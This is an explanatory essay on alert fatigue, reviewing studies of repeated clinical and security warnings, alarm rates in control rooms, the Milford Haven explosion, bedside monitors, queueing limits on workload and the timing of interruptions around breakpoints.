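In one study, doctors responded less often to a repeated alert over time. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, recorded how 178 physicians responded to an electronic-record alert about recruiting patients for an ongoing clinical trial. They responded to about half of the alerts at first. The response rate fell by 2.7% in each two-week period and was still 35% in week 36, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. The decline was steeper among community doctors than among those at universities.

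Referrals to the trial fell much further, from about 33% of alerts to 9%. The share of responses that led to a referral fell from roughly two in three to about one in four. Habituation could explain why doctors responded to fewer alerts, but it doesn't easily explain why those who still responded referred so few patients. These doctors may have run out of suitable patients, or learned that few of the patients flagged by the alert were able or willing to take part. Comparing them with doctors who first saw the alert in week 36 would help to separate these explanations.

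### Security warnings in the scanner and on the phone

Experiments on computer security come closer to isolating the effect of repetition, because researchers can keep a warning's accuracy constant while changing its frequency or appearance. In two online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise, participants saw the same dialog box repeatedly until its message changed. In the first, only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the second, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to a third. People habituated in this way would probably also miss a change from a routine alert to an urgent one.

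Vance and colleagues used functional MRI, which measures brain activity, and an eye tracker to study habituation over five consecutive days of a working week. Each day, the 15 participants lay in a scanner and rated the severity of warnings that appeared for three seconds each. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another 20 appeared in four versions each day: with a warning symbol, on a red background, with a jiggling motion or zooming in. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day, to distinguish habituation from general tiredness.

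Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell as the warnings repeated, and participants looked at fewer points on them, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Both measures fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. Distrust is an unlikely cause, because no warning in the scanner could turn out to be true or false.

Attention partly recovered overnight. On average, participants looked at 0.37 more points on a warning at its first showing of the day than at its last showing the day before. The eye-tracking results imply a loss of about 0.76 points over the four showings in a day, so participants regained roughly half of the day's loss after a night without warnings. Attention to the changing warnings did not recover any more than attention to the fixed ones.

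Few people outside a laboratory see 160 warnings in a quarter of an hour, and someone who only glances at a warning may still recognise it and respond correctly. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 102 students used their own Android phones for three weeks. Each weekday, the students had to pick, install and rank three apps from a store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app required. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that required one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card, and had used a quiz to check that they knew the list.

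The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and about one in three warnings listed a forbidden permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students and changed at random among four designs for the other 47. The researchers introduced a new set of four designs every four days. Both groups at first rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the group with the fixed warning rejected 55% and the group with the changing warning rejected 76%.

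No one who installed a risky app was harmed, so students may have concluded that the warnings did not signal real danger. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this possible cry-wolf effect. But the lack of harm was the same in both groups, which differed only in whether the warning's appearance changed. On a simple reading, the unchanging appearance caused 21 points of the 32-point decline. The other 11 may reflect distrust, boredom or habituation to the changing warnings.

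That reading assumes that changing the design helped. Half of the 16 designs in the changing group were animated, so they may have held attention because they were more conspicuous. A group that saw the same animated warning every time would have shown how much this contributed. Both groups started at 87%, which suggests that conspicuousness made little difference at first, though neither group had much room to do better. Students also had a practical reason to accept an app despite the warning, since rejecting it meant looking for another to complete the day's three.

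Breaks helped on the phones too, where students' odds of rejecting a risky app were about twice as high after at least a day without warnings. But the estimate is imprecise and would narrowly miss significance in the usual two-sided test. There was no sign that breaks helped the group with changing warnings more than other students.

Hospital doctors describe a similar cycle. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One described the routine as "it's an ECG one, cancel, it's an ACD one, cancel". Some had stopped cancelling alerts this way after making a mistake or changing roles, but the habit tended to return. Many said it let them recognise alerts quickly and effectively, and that they often didn't feel fatigued by it. Interviews can't measure how many important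 alerts the doctors cancelled.

### Repetition or poor design?

Repetition alone does not seem to determine how people respond to browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in May and June 2013. Users continued past only 9% to 23% of the warnings about sites listed as spreading malicious software or stealing passwords, and those warnings were almost always right. Both browsers have changed since then.

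Results varied much more for certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot verify a website's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the owner has set up the site badly. Users continued past 33.0% of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt take the gap as a sign that a warning's design can have a large effect. Chrome users could continue with one click, whereas Firefox users needed three and had to go through an extra dialog box. Many users were paying some attention. In Chrome, the share who continued varied with the type of error, and in Firefox a fifth of those who continued changed a default setting while doing so.

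The comparison doesn't separate the effect of design from that of repetition, though. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site's certificate and did not ask again, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Suppose a person visits a badly configured site ten times, continuing each time, and turns back once from an unfamiliar site. That person continues past ten of 11 warnings in Chrome (91%), but past one of only two in Firefox (50%). Part of the gap between the browsers could therefore come from counting the same decision many times, and part from habituation to the extra warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that users paid less attention when warnings were more frequent.

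Laboratory studies have compared different designs of browser warning. Egelman and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people, and those who followed the links saw one of three warnings. Nobody who saw Firefox's warning, which blocked the page, gave away their details. Among Internet Explorer users, 45% did so after a warning that blocked the page and 90% after a passive one. Results for certificate warnings are less consistent. Sunshine and colleagues found that 55% of participants continued to a bank's website past a Firefox 3 warning, compared with 90% in Internet Explorer 7. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the study, 80% continued past the similar warning in Firefox 3.5, compared with 72% in Internet Explorer, and more than 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to continue.

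On this evidence, design probably explains more of the difference between warnings, while repetition better explains why responses to the same warning decline. In Egelman's study, responses to a passive warning and one that blocked the page differed by 45 points, and responses to the two blocking warnings differed by just as much. In the phone experiment, responses to an unchanging warning fell by 32 points over three weeks, and not all of that decline was habituation. Design also determines much of the repetition, because designers choose whether the software saves an answer or shows the same question at every visit.

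Removing needless repeats is therefore a better first step than redesigning the warning box, since it saves people time whether their problem is overload, distrust or habituation. Varying a warning's appearance suits warnings that have to recur and are usually right. If a warning is usually wrong, varying its appearance would draw people's attention to more false alarms, which they would still have good reason to ignore. The same distinction matters for AI coding agents, where developers block fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on. Changing the prompt's appearance will help only to the extent that they have stopped looking at it.

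## Alert volume and the limits of human workload

Each alert takes time to handle, so someone who trusts an alerting system and reads every message can still fall behind, even if every alert is true and needs action. The effect of alert volume is easy to underestimate because delays stay short until a person is almost fully occupied, then grow very quickly.

### A queue of true alerts

Suppose one person handles alerts that take two minutes each on average, so they can deal with 30 an hour. If 20 arrive each hour, the person is busy for only two thirds of the time. Even so, an average alert takes six minutes from arrival to completion, because some alerts arrive while the person is working on others. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mean delay, including handling, is

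W = 1 / (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of alerts that arrive per hour and μ is the number the person can handle per hour.

| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Mean delay, including handling | Mean number of unfinished alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 3 minutes | 0.5 |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 2 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |

The delay depends on the spare capacity, μ − λ, which is ten alerts an hour in the second row and one in the last. If 30 or more alerts arrive each hour, the queue keeps growing.

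The model assumes that alerts arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. It also assumes that one person takes the alerts in order, never gives up on one, never speeds up and has no other work. The averages apply only once the queue has reached a steady state. At 29 alerts an hour, that would take days of continuous work, so someone who starts a shift with an empty queue would see shorter delays than those in the table.

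Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. Alerts often come in bursts, because one failure can set off many of them, and bursts lengthen the queue. Most people also have other work. If it takes up 20 minutes of every hour, the person can handle only 20 alerts an hour, and the workload that previously caused a six-minute delay now makes the queue grow indefinitely.

The formula also helps explain why people skim alerts. At 29 alerts an hour, spending 12 seconds less on each one reduces the mean delay from an hour to 14 minutes. This large benefit is immediate, while the harm from skimming appears only when a skimmed alert turns out to be important.

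### Alarm rates in control rooms

Engineers who run refineries, chemical plants and pipelines have set numerical limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. The best-known limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association in Britain, and from ISA-18.2, an American standard with an international counterpart, IEC 62682. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, compiles benchmarks from the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

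| Measure, for one operator | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in stable operation | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Up to 20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Up to 2.5% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage them. By the usual definition, it begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

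The target of one alarm per ten minutes reflects an estimate of response time. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover before dealing with another alarm. This is a reasonable engineering judgement, but operators can often start on a second alarm while they wait for the first correction to take effect.

*Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) explains that EEMUA 191 draws heavily on a 1997 report by Bransby and Jenkinson for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Honeywell's *Synopsis*, a summary of conference papers, says a survey of alarm management for HSE was based on site visits and questionnaires. Such a survey can show how many alarms operators receive and how many they find tolerable, but not the alarm rate at which their performance begins to suffer.

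Many control rooms exceed the target. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a survey of 37 operator consoles that found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, and an HSE study that reported five. If the benchmarks marked the limit of what people can handle, many operators would be overloaded on an ordinary day.

To test the benchmarks, an industry consortium commissioned experiments on a pipeline simulator at Louisiana State University. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) reports results from 39 students, who worked at rates of one, two, five, ten and 20 alarms per ten minutes. Response times were about the same at the four lower rates, but performance fell severely at 20. Participants responded faster when the display grouped alarms by priority instead of listing them in order of arrival.

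In a follow-up study, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju (2011) tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour simulations at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Response times differed significantly between the two highest rates. According to Chemical Processing, the operators were about as fast as the students at ten alarms per ten minutes but about twice as fast at 20, so experience made a difference only when the work became demanding.

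The operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate, 15 alarms every ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds at the highest, 30 every ten minutes. If these figures measure the time spent on each alarm, the alarms took up just under five of every ten minutes at the lowest rate but would have needed almost 13 at the highest, where a queue did form. At 19 seconds each, 30 alarms would have taken nine and a half minutes, and the operators might just have kept up. But they needed longer to assess each new alarm when many others were active, so the extra alarms added to their workload and also reduced the number they could handle in the time.

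These experiments give some support to the definition of an alarm flood, since the students' performance worsened somewhere between 10 and 20 alarms per 10 minutes. They give much less support to one alarm per 10 minutes as a limit on what people can handle. The lead researchers call the published benchmarks conservative. They point out that the simulations left out most of an operator's other work, so the rates at which performance fell are closer to upper limits than to safe working levels. An hour in a simulator also can't show how people respond after months of alarms that need no action. The lower target may still be useful because it leaves time for other work and sudden bursts of alarms.

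### How people cope with too many alerts

People who can't keep up usually start by delaying the alerts that seem least important, which is sensible as long as the priorities are right. As the alarm rate rose in the simulator, operators kept responding to high- and medium-priority alarms at about the same speed but spent less time on low-priority ones, which began to pile up at 30 alarms per ten minutes.

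People also respond by reading alerts selectively. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, a review and experiment on industrial alarms by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, cites a 1972 study in which seven alarms came up at once. A skilled operator appeared never to use more than four of them and often used only one. Skilled operators tend to settle on a likely explanation and check it against selected readings. This saves time when the fault is familiar, but an unusual fault may show up only in alarms the operator skipped.

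Operators cannot exercise such judgement when they dismiss alarms in bulk. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm*, an article in the offshore energy trade press, describes plant upsets that set off several hundred alarms in the first ten minutes. Operators then effectively abandon the alarm system and acknowledge alarms without looking at them. The article gives no figures for how often this happens. A 1984 study by Zwaga and Veldkamp similarly reported that when alarms kept switching on and off, operators tended to acknowledge them before working out where they came from. On some panels all acknowledged alarms look the same, so operators who acknowledged a new one too quickly then had to search for it.

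People also switch alarms off. In 1989, Sorkin wrote that people regularly disabled warning systems in locomotives, aircraft and process plants. He blamed false alarms and unpleasant sounds as well as high alarm rates, so these cases do not isolate the effect of the number of alarms. Switching off an alarm has the most lasting effect of these responses because it also removes future alerts, including those that would arrive when the person has plenty of time. Many control systems offer a safer alternative called shelving, which hides an alarm for a limited time.

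People may ignore alarms even when they have time to check them. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions in 1998 killed two people and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which came at 300 to 400 a day. That is about one every four minutes, close to the average in the survey of 37 consoles. An operator could probably have checked each one, so distrust or habituation is a better explanation for the routine neglect. During one incident at the plant, however, 8,500 alarms came at 12 a minute, too many for any operator to assess.

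Doctors often say they ignore computerised advice because they lack time, but few researchers have measured how much time it takes. *Workload and workflow implications* (Fletcher, Burns and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 87 studies of decision-support software in general practice. In one Dutch study of software that recommended ways to prevent strokes, more than three quarters of the GPs said they did not open the recommendations for reasons related to a lack of time. But most of the reviewed studies relied on what clinicians said about their workload.

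Where researchers also measured time, the results sometimes conflicted with those impressions. About half of the users of an American system for children's clinics said that it slowed the clinic down, but informal timing in one clinic found no significant delay. Perceived workload still matters, since a doctor who feels short of time may dismiss an alert even when timing shows no delay. The role of perceived workload also fits the study by Ancker and colleagues, in which acceptance fell as the number of reminders per visit rose, but not detectably as the number of patients rose.

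### The Milford Haven explosion

The explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is the standard example of an alarm flood. An electrical storm disturbed the plant that morning, and operators spent the next five hours trying to bring it back under control. During that time, liquid flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The vessel overfilled, and liquid reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded and injured 26 people.

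The control system showed the outlet valve as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the investigation by HSE, the regulator. An overview of the process might have helped operators notice that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, but the control room displays did not include one.

HSE's investigators found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. If they divided the alarms equally, each had to deal with one about every five seconds, or 125 in ten minutes. That is more than 12 times the threshold for an alarm flood and about four times the rate at which the experienced operators in the simulator fell behind. The problem had already lasted for hours, so the two operators were also working in far worse conditions than those in the simulator.

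Fewer alarms alone would not have corrected the false valve reading. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. But the number of alarms took away time the operators could have used to question the reading and compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out. HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. One accident is not enough to establish whether fewer alarms would have prevented the explosion.

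### Monitors at the bedside

Hospital monitors sound alarms when measurements such as heart rate or blood oxygen leave a set range. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded all the monitor alarms in five adult intensive care units at an American hospital over 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible. Of 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms checked by hand, about 89% were false.

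A nurse looking after two such patients would get about 16 alarms an hour from them. If each took two minutes to check, alarms would take up just over half of the nurse's time. Nurses can dismiss many alarms at a glance, but they also hear other patients' alarms and have a lot of other work.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses' responses to alarms at a children's hospital. Nurses responded more slowly if, in the previous two hours, they had received more alarms that needed no action. The earlier alarms may have made nurses trust later ones less (a cry-wolf effect), or may have put them behind with other work. More accurate alarms would help in both cases, while extra staff would help mainly in the second. The study was observational, and patients whose monitors often sound may differ from others in ways that affect how quickly a nurse comes.

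Wearable sensors are extending continuous monitoring from intensive care to ordinary wards, where staff usually measure vital signs every four to six hours. Shaw, Shaw and Janes (2026), in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, reviewed 67 studies from 19 countries. The devices consistently helped staff recognise deterioration earlier, but results for length of stay and transfers to intensive care were mixed. Staff reported better awareness of their patients' condition, but also alarm overload and extra work. The review did not assess the quality of the studies, so it shows which effects were reported but not how large they are.

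Whether wearables save nurses time depends heavily on how many alerts they produce. One set of manual measurements takes about five minutes, so four to six sets a day take 20 to 30 minutes per patient. If a wearable replaced all of them and each alert took two minutes to deal with, 10 to 15 alerts per patient per day would use up the time saved. Even a device with a low error rate could produce that many. A device that checks a patient every minute makes 1,440 checks a day, so if one check in 100 raised a false alert, there would be about 14 false alerts a day for that patient.

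Earlier recognition helps patients only if somebody acts on it. A monitor might detect a problem hours before the next round of manual measurements, but some of that time is lost if the alert waits in a queue. Such delays may be one reason for the mixed results on later outcomes, though hospitals also differ in their patients and in how they use the devices.

### What happens when alert volume falls

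Engineers can reduce the number of alarms in a plant in several ways. They can require a reading to stay beyond its limit for a few seconds before an alarm sounds, which prevents repeated alarms from a value that hovers around the limit. They can suppress alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is meant to be off. They can also write rules to group related alarms or show only the likely cause. Because a few badly configured alarms often produce a large share of the total, the IChemE Safety Centre recommends starting with these "bad actors" before reviewing the full list.

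These methods reduce the number of alarms. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1985 estimate that combining them would probably remove at least half of the alarms during plant incidents. The benefit to operators is much less clear. In a 1989 experiment, Sanquist and Fujita compared a conventional alarm display with an advanced one that cut the number of alarms by 80%. Operators with the advanced display took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. Baker and colleagues tested another alarm-reduction system in 1985 and could not show that it improved performance.

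Stanton and colleagues suggest that the missing alarms contained useful information. An alarm that needs no action can still show an operator which part of the plant was affected first or how a fault is spreading. Without it, the operator has to look for that information elsewhere. But Sanquist and Fujita's advanced display also coded alarms by colour, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer alarms from that of a different display. Sanquist and Fujita interpreted the extra actions more favourably, as a sign of better diagnosis and control. This is less convincing because the operators didn't resolve the problem sooner.

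When a plant removes unneeded alarms, fewer alarms arrive per minute and a larger share of them need action. Stanton and colleagues then ran an experiment to separate the effects of these two changes. They had 45 people sort messages from a real power plant into four kinds of target alarm and a non-target category, and compare rotated shapes whenever they had time. A message appeared every one, four or eight seconds, and targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages. Participants detected targets less well at one message per second than at the two slower rates, with no detectable difference between those two. The share of targets had no significant effect.

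The queue model predicts this pattern for the alert rate. Reducing the rate shortens delays a great deal when people are near or over their limit, but only a little once they can keep up comfortably. In the earlier example, going from 29 alerts an hour to 19 cuts the mean delay from an hour to about five and a half minutes, while going from 19 to nine saves less than three minutes more.

The result on the share of targets is weaker. The experiment had only five people in each combination of rate and share, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also knew which messages counted as targets and could recognise them by reading, whereas an operator who has learned that most alarms are false has to decide whether to believe each one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that removing false alarms is pointless, and research on the cry-wolf effect gives good reason to remove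 them even when people have time to spare.

Sorting messages is also much quicker than responding to them. Hollywell and Marshall, whose 1994 experiment Stanton and colleagues describe, considered 15 messages a minute comfortable for control room operators with no other tasks. That is five times the rate at which operators in the Louisiana simulator fell behind. The Louisiana operators had to assess and correct a problem for each alarm, so a limit based on reading speed would badly underestimate their workload.

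Deciding which alarms to remove is difficult. EEMUA 191 includes a questionnaire in which operators rate each alarm on a five-step scale that runs from requiring action to being a nuisance. Atkinson gave it to qualified operators with at least three years' experience after they had seen the same alarms in the same simulated incidents. Thirteen operators rated 28 alarms in one scenario, and six rated 23 in another. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was about 0.18 in the first scenario and 0.20 in the second. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

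Some of the disagreement may come from the questionnaire, which gives little guidance on how to distinguish an alarm that operators only need to note from one that is of little use. Even so, removing every alarm that one operator calls a nuisance may take away alarms that the next shift relies on. Repeated alarms from a faulty sensor are safer to remove first, because they add no new information about the plant. Before removing others, engineers could replay past incidents in a simulator with and without those alarms, and compare how quickly and accurately operators find the fault.

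## Timing alerts around the person's work

Even an alert that deserves a person's attention can arrive at a bad moment. If a message takes ten seconds to read and arrives between two jobs, it delays the person by little more than that, but someone halfway through a calculation may also have to start it again. Most research on timing measures this damage to the interrupted work. A smaller set of experiments tests whether bad timing also makes people respond less well to the alert itself.

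### What an interruption costs

To return to interrupted work, a person has to remember what they were trying to do and how far they had got. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that goals are ordinary memories, as easily forgotten as any other. Psychologists had often modelled goals as a stack, in which finishing the newest goal automatically brings back the one beneath it.

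In their model, each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what the person does. Old goals fade gradually, so they linger as mental clutter. A new goal takes time to become more active than this clutter and take over. When an alert interrupts someone, answering it becomes the most active goal and the original goal starts to fade. Afterwards, the person needs a cue, such as a half-typed line on the screen, to bring the original goal back. The cue has to be there both when the person stops, so that they can link it to the goal, and when they return.

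The model also explains why interruptions cause errors. Activation fluctuates at random, so the person sometimes acts on a goal that is slightly less active on average, and may repeat a finished step or skip one. Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people set aside and resume many goals as they move discs between pegs.

Other researchers have since tested the model by deliberately interrupting people. They often measure the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the person's first action on the original task. Hodgetts and Jones, in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, interrupted people as they solved a similar puzzle. People took longer to resume after longer or more complex interruptions. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found the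 same in three experiments. The effect of duration appeared even for interruptions of up to a minute, about as long as many alerts take.

In another series of experiments, Hodgetts and Jones found that people resumed faster if they had a brief chance to prepare before the interrupting task began, and more slowly if the visual cues had changed in the meantime. An alert box that suddenly covers the work hides the cues just when the person needs to note them, so a small signal a few seconds before the box opens should shorten the resumption lag. The signal matters less for an alert that needs an answer within seconds.

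Even short resumption lags add up. Someone who handles 20 two-minute alerts an hour has 20 minutes left for other work. A resumption lag of 15 seconds after each alert would use up five of those minutes.

### Breakpoints

A breakpoint is a boundary between two parts of a task, such as the end of a paragraph or the moment after sending an email. At that point the person has few unfinished goals to hold in memory, so an interruption should be less disruptive. Breakpoints can be fine, such as the end of a sentence, or coarse, such as the end of a document.

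Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, had 50 people do typical computer tasks and gave them additional tasks either in the middle of a main task or between two main tasks. Interruptions in the middle made people slower, more error-prone, more annoyed and more anxious. Everyone did the same kinds of work in both conditions, so the amount of work can't explain the difference. Bailey, Konstan and Carlis (2001), who also reported an experiment with 50 people, found that the harm depended on a person's mental load when interrupted.

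A system in real use has to detect breakpoints automatically. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, built statistical models to detect three sizes of breakpoint in tasks they had not been trained on. The models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were poor at distinguishing the three sizes. In a second study, people were less frustrated and reacted faster when the system held notifications until a breakpoint than when it delivered them immediately. The best size of breakpoint depended on how relevant the notification was to the person's work.

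Changes in physical activity may also be breakpoints. *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* describes a study by Ho and Intille in which body-worn sensors detected when people went from sitting to standing or walking. People said they were more receptive to interruptions at these moments than at random times.

Frustration matters even when an alert concerns safety, because it affects whether later alerts reach the person. According to *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018), annoying notifications lead some people to uninstall the application that sends them.

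### Answering an alert during another task

These experiments mainly measured how an interruption affects a person's work and mood. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) examined how it affects their answer to the alert. Psychologists have two main explanations for why people do worse at two tasks when they do both at once. People may divide a limited mental capacity between the tasks, or some mental operations may handle only one task at a time, so the other has to wait. Both explanations predict worse answers to an alert that arrives in the middle of a task.

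In the first experiment, 24 people learned which permissions a browser extension should never have, and had to pass a quiz before continuing. They then lay in a brain scanner and accepted or rejected extensions based on permission warnings. In one condition, participants memorised a seven-digit code, answered a warning and then picked out the code from a list. In another, the warning came after they had picked out the code. In a third, they only answered warnings. Each participant answered 18 warnings per condition, with about seven seconds for each.

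Participants went against their training on 22.9% of the warnings that arrived while they were holding a code in memory, compared with 8.8% of those that came just after the memory task and 7.4% when there was no memory task. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so waiting a few seconds removed almost all of the additional errors. Participants also showed less activity during the memory task in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region involved in recalling facts. Those whose activity fell most tended to make the most additional errors, which suggests that they had trouble recalling the rules they had learned.

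This is good evidence that timing affects judgement, because the warnings had right answers that participants had shown they knew. But a single error rate doesn't show whether distracted participants accepted more dangerous extensions, rejected more harmless ones or both. The memory task was also unusually demanding, because anyone who stopped rehearsing the code was likely to forget it. A person reading an article when a warning appears has less to lose by giving the warning their full attention.

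For their second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues worked with Google engineers on a real Chrome message that offered to remove unwanted software. They paid 856 people online to watch a 30-second video, summarise it on another website and copy a confirmation code to a payment page. The message appeared at one of nine moments and stayed on the screen until the person answered it or closed the page.

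| When the message appeared | Share of people who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| While waiting for the website to process the video | 24% |
| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page opened | 45% |
| On moving to the second website | 46% |
| While moving the mouse to close the page | 74% |
| While typing the summary | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the confirmation code | 87% |

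The message did better at all five moments between tasks or during a wait than at any of the four moments in the middle of an activity. It did best during waits, probably because people had nothing else to do. A breakpoint is less of a pause when another task is already in view, and almost half of the people who saw the message at such a point ignored it.

Some of the differences may have other causes. People who saw the message while copying the code were one step from being paid, and those moving to close the page had little time left to answer. The researchers adjusted statistically for how long the message was visible, but that can only partly correct for the difference in time.

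The second experiment also used a different measure from the first. It counted clicking "Dismiss" as a response, because some people in a pilot test had dismissed the message after reasonably suspecting that it was itself malicious. The percentages therefore show how many people noticed the message and dealt with it, not how many decided well. Mouse movements give a hint of how carefully people responded. When the message appeared between tasks, they moved the mouse more slowly and less directly towards the button, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were reading.

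### Four ways to time an interruption

In the late 1990s, the researcher Daniel McFarlane distinguished four methods of deciding when to interrupt someone.

| Method | When the message appears | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At once, and the person has to respond | It ignores what the person is doing |
| Negotiated | When the person chooses, after a signal that a message is waiting | The person may put it off for too long |
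| Mediated | When software judges that the person can take it | The software may judge badly |
| Scheduled | At fixed times | The message waits even if the person is free |

McFarlane compared the methods in an experiment with 36 people, who played a computer game while matching tasks interrupted them. No method was best on every measure. Negotiation gave good results overall, and he recommended it unless small differences in response time are critical. Immediate interruption has the advantage in those cases.

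Negotiation probably did well because the player knew more about the state of the game than any software did. It also gave the player a moment to prepare, which helped people resume faster in the puzzle experiments. But the player could see how much harm a delay would do, while someone who sees only that "a message is waiting" doesn't know whether it can wait. A negotiated alert therefore has to include enough information for the person to decide, and reading that information is itself a smaller interruption.

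### Waiting, but not for too long

In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) studied bounded deferral, which combines the mediated and immediate methods. If the person is busy, the system holds the message until they become free or a time limit runs out. More urgent messages have shorter limits, and the most urgent arrive immediately.

When there is a real deadline, it determines how long the system can wait for a breakpoint. Suppose a monitoring system detects at 14:20 that a website's security certificate will expire at 15:00. Renewing the certificate takes ten minutes, and the team wants a five-minute margin in case something goes wrong. The engineer has to see the alert by 14:45, so the system can wait up to 25 minutes.

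Whether a breakpoint comes in time depends on how often the engineer reaches one. If breakpoints come at random and the average wait for the next one is m minutes, the chance of reaching one within a limit of B minutes is

1 − e^(−B/m),

and the average delay is m times that chance. The table assumes an average wait of ten minutes.

| Limit | Alerts that reach a breakpoint in time | Average delay |
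|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 18% | 1.8 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 6.3 minutes |
| 25 minutes | 92% | 9.2 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 99.8% | 10 minutes |

If alerts can wait up to 25 minutes for a breakpoint, only about one in 12 would interrupt the engineer mid-task. Extending the limit to an hour would help little. A two-minute limit would rarely prevent an interruption when breakpoints are this far apart, but it often would for someone who reaches one every minute. The right limit therefore depends on the person's work as well as the urgency of the message.

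The calculation also assumes that the engineer deals with the alert as soon as it appears. If other alerts are already waiting, the system has to subtract the time they will take. Delaying an approval request is worse than delaying many other alerts, because the AI agent may stand idle until it gets an answer.

Deferring alerts also makes the absence of an alert weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. With a 25-minute limit, the system may have detected a problem 25 minutes before the person hears of it. A small indicator that an alert is waiting would help, although some people will feel compelled to look at the alert.

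Batching is a form of scheduled interruption in which the system collects messages and delivers them together. Its main benefit is fewer resumption lags, because ten alerts in one batch interrupt the person's work once instead of ten times. However, it delays messages by an average of half the interval between batches, or 30 minutes for hourly batches. Hourly batches would deliver only about 42% of alerts like the one about the certificate within 25 minutes. A batch also presents many decisions in a row, which may tempt people to skim them.

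In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues assigned people to different notification schedules in a field experiment. Those who received notifications in three batches a day reported feeling more attentive and productive than those who received them as usual. Hourly batches didn't clearly help, and people who received no notifications felt more anxious. These results mostly concern ordinary messages and how people felt, so they are weak evidence of how well people would judge a batch of warnings.

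People's anxiety without notifications suggests that they want to know what they are missing. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) recorded office workers' computer use over two weeks, with and without email notifications. With notifications off, some workers concentrated better, but others interrupted themselves more often to check for new mail. A system that holds back alerts may therefore prevent fewer interruptions than it appears to, unless people trust it to pass on anything urgent.

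### Reminders on opening a patient's record

An alert can come at a convenient moment to interrupt someone but before they can use the information. The reminders that Ancker and colleagues studied usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record, which is a breakpoint between one patient and the next. But a reminder about a vaccine may be no use until the end of the visit. Until then, the clinician has to remember it while listening to the patient, and according to Altmann and Trafton's model, they will need a cue to recall it.

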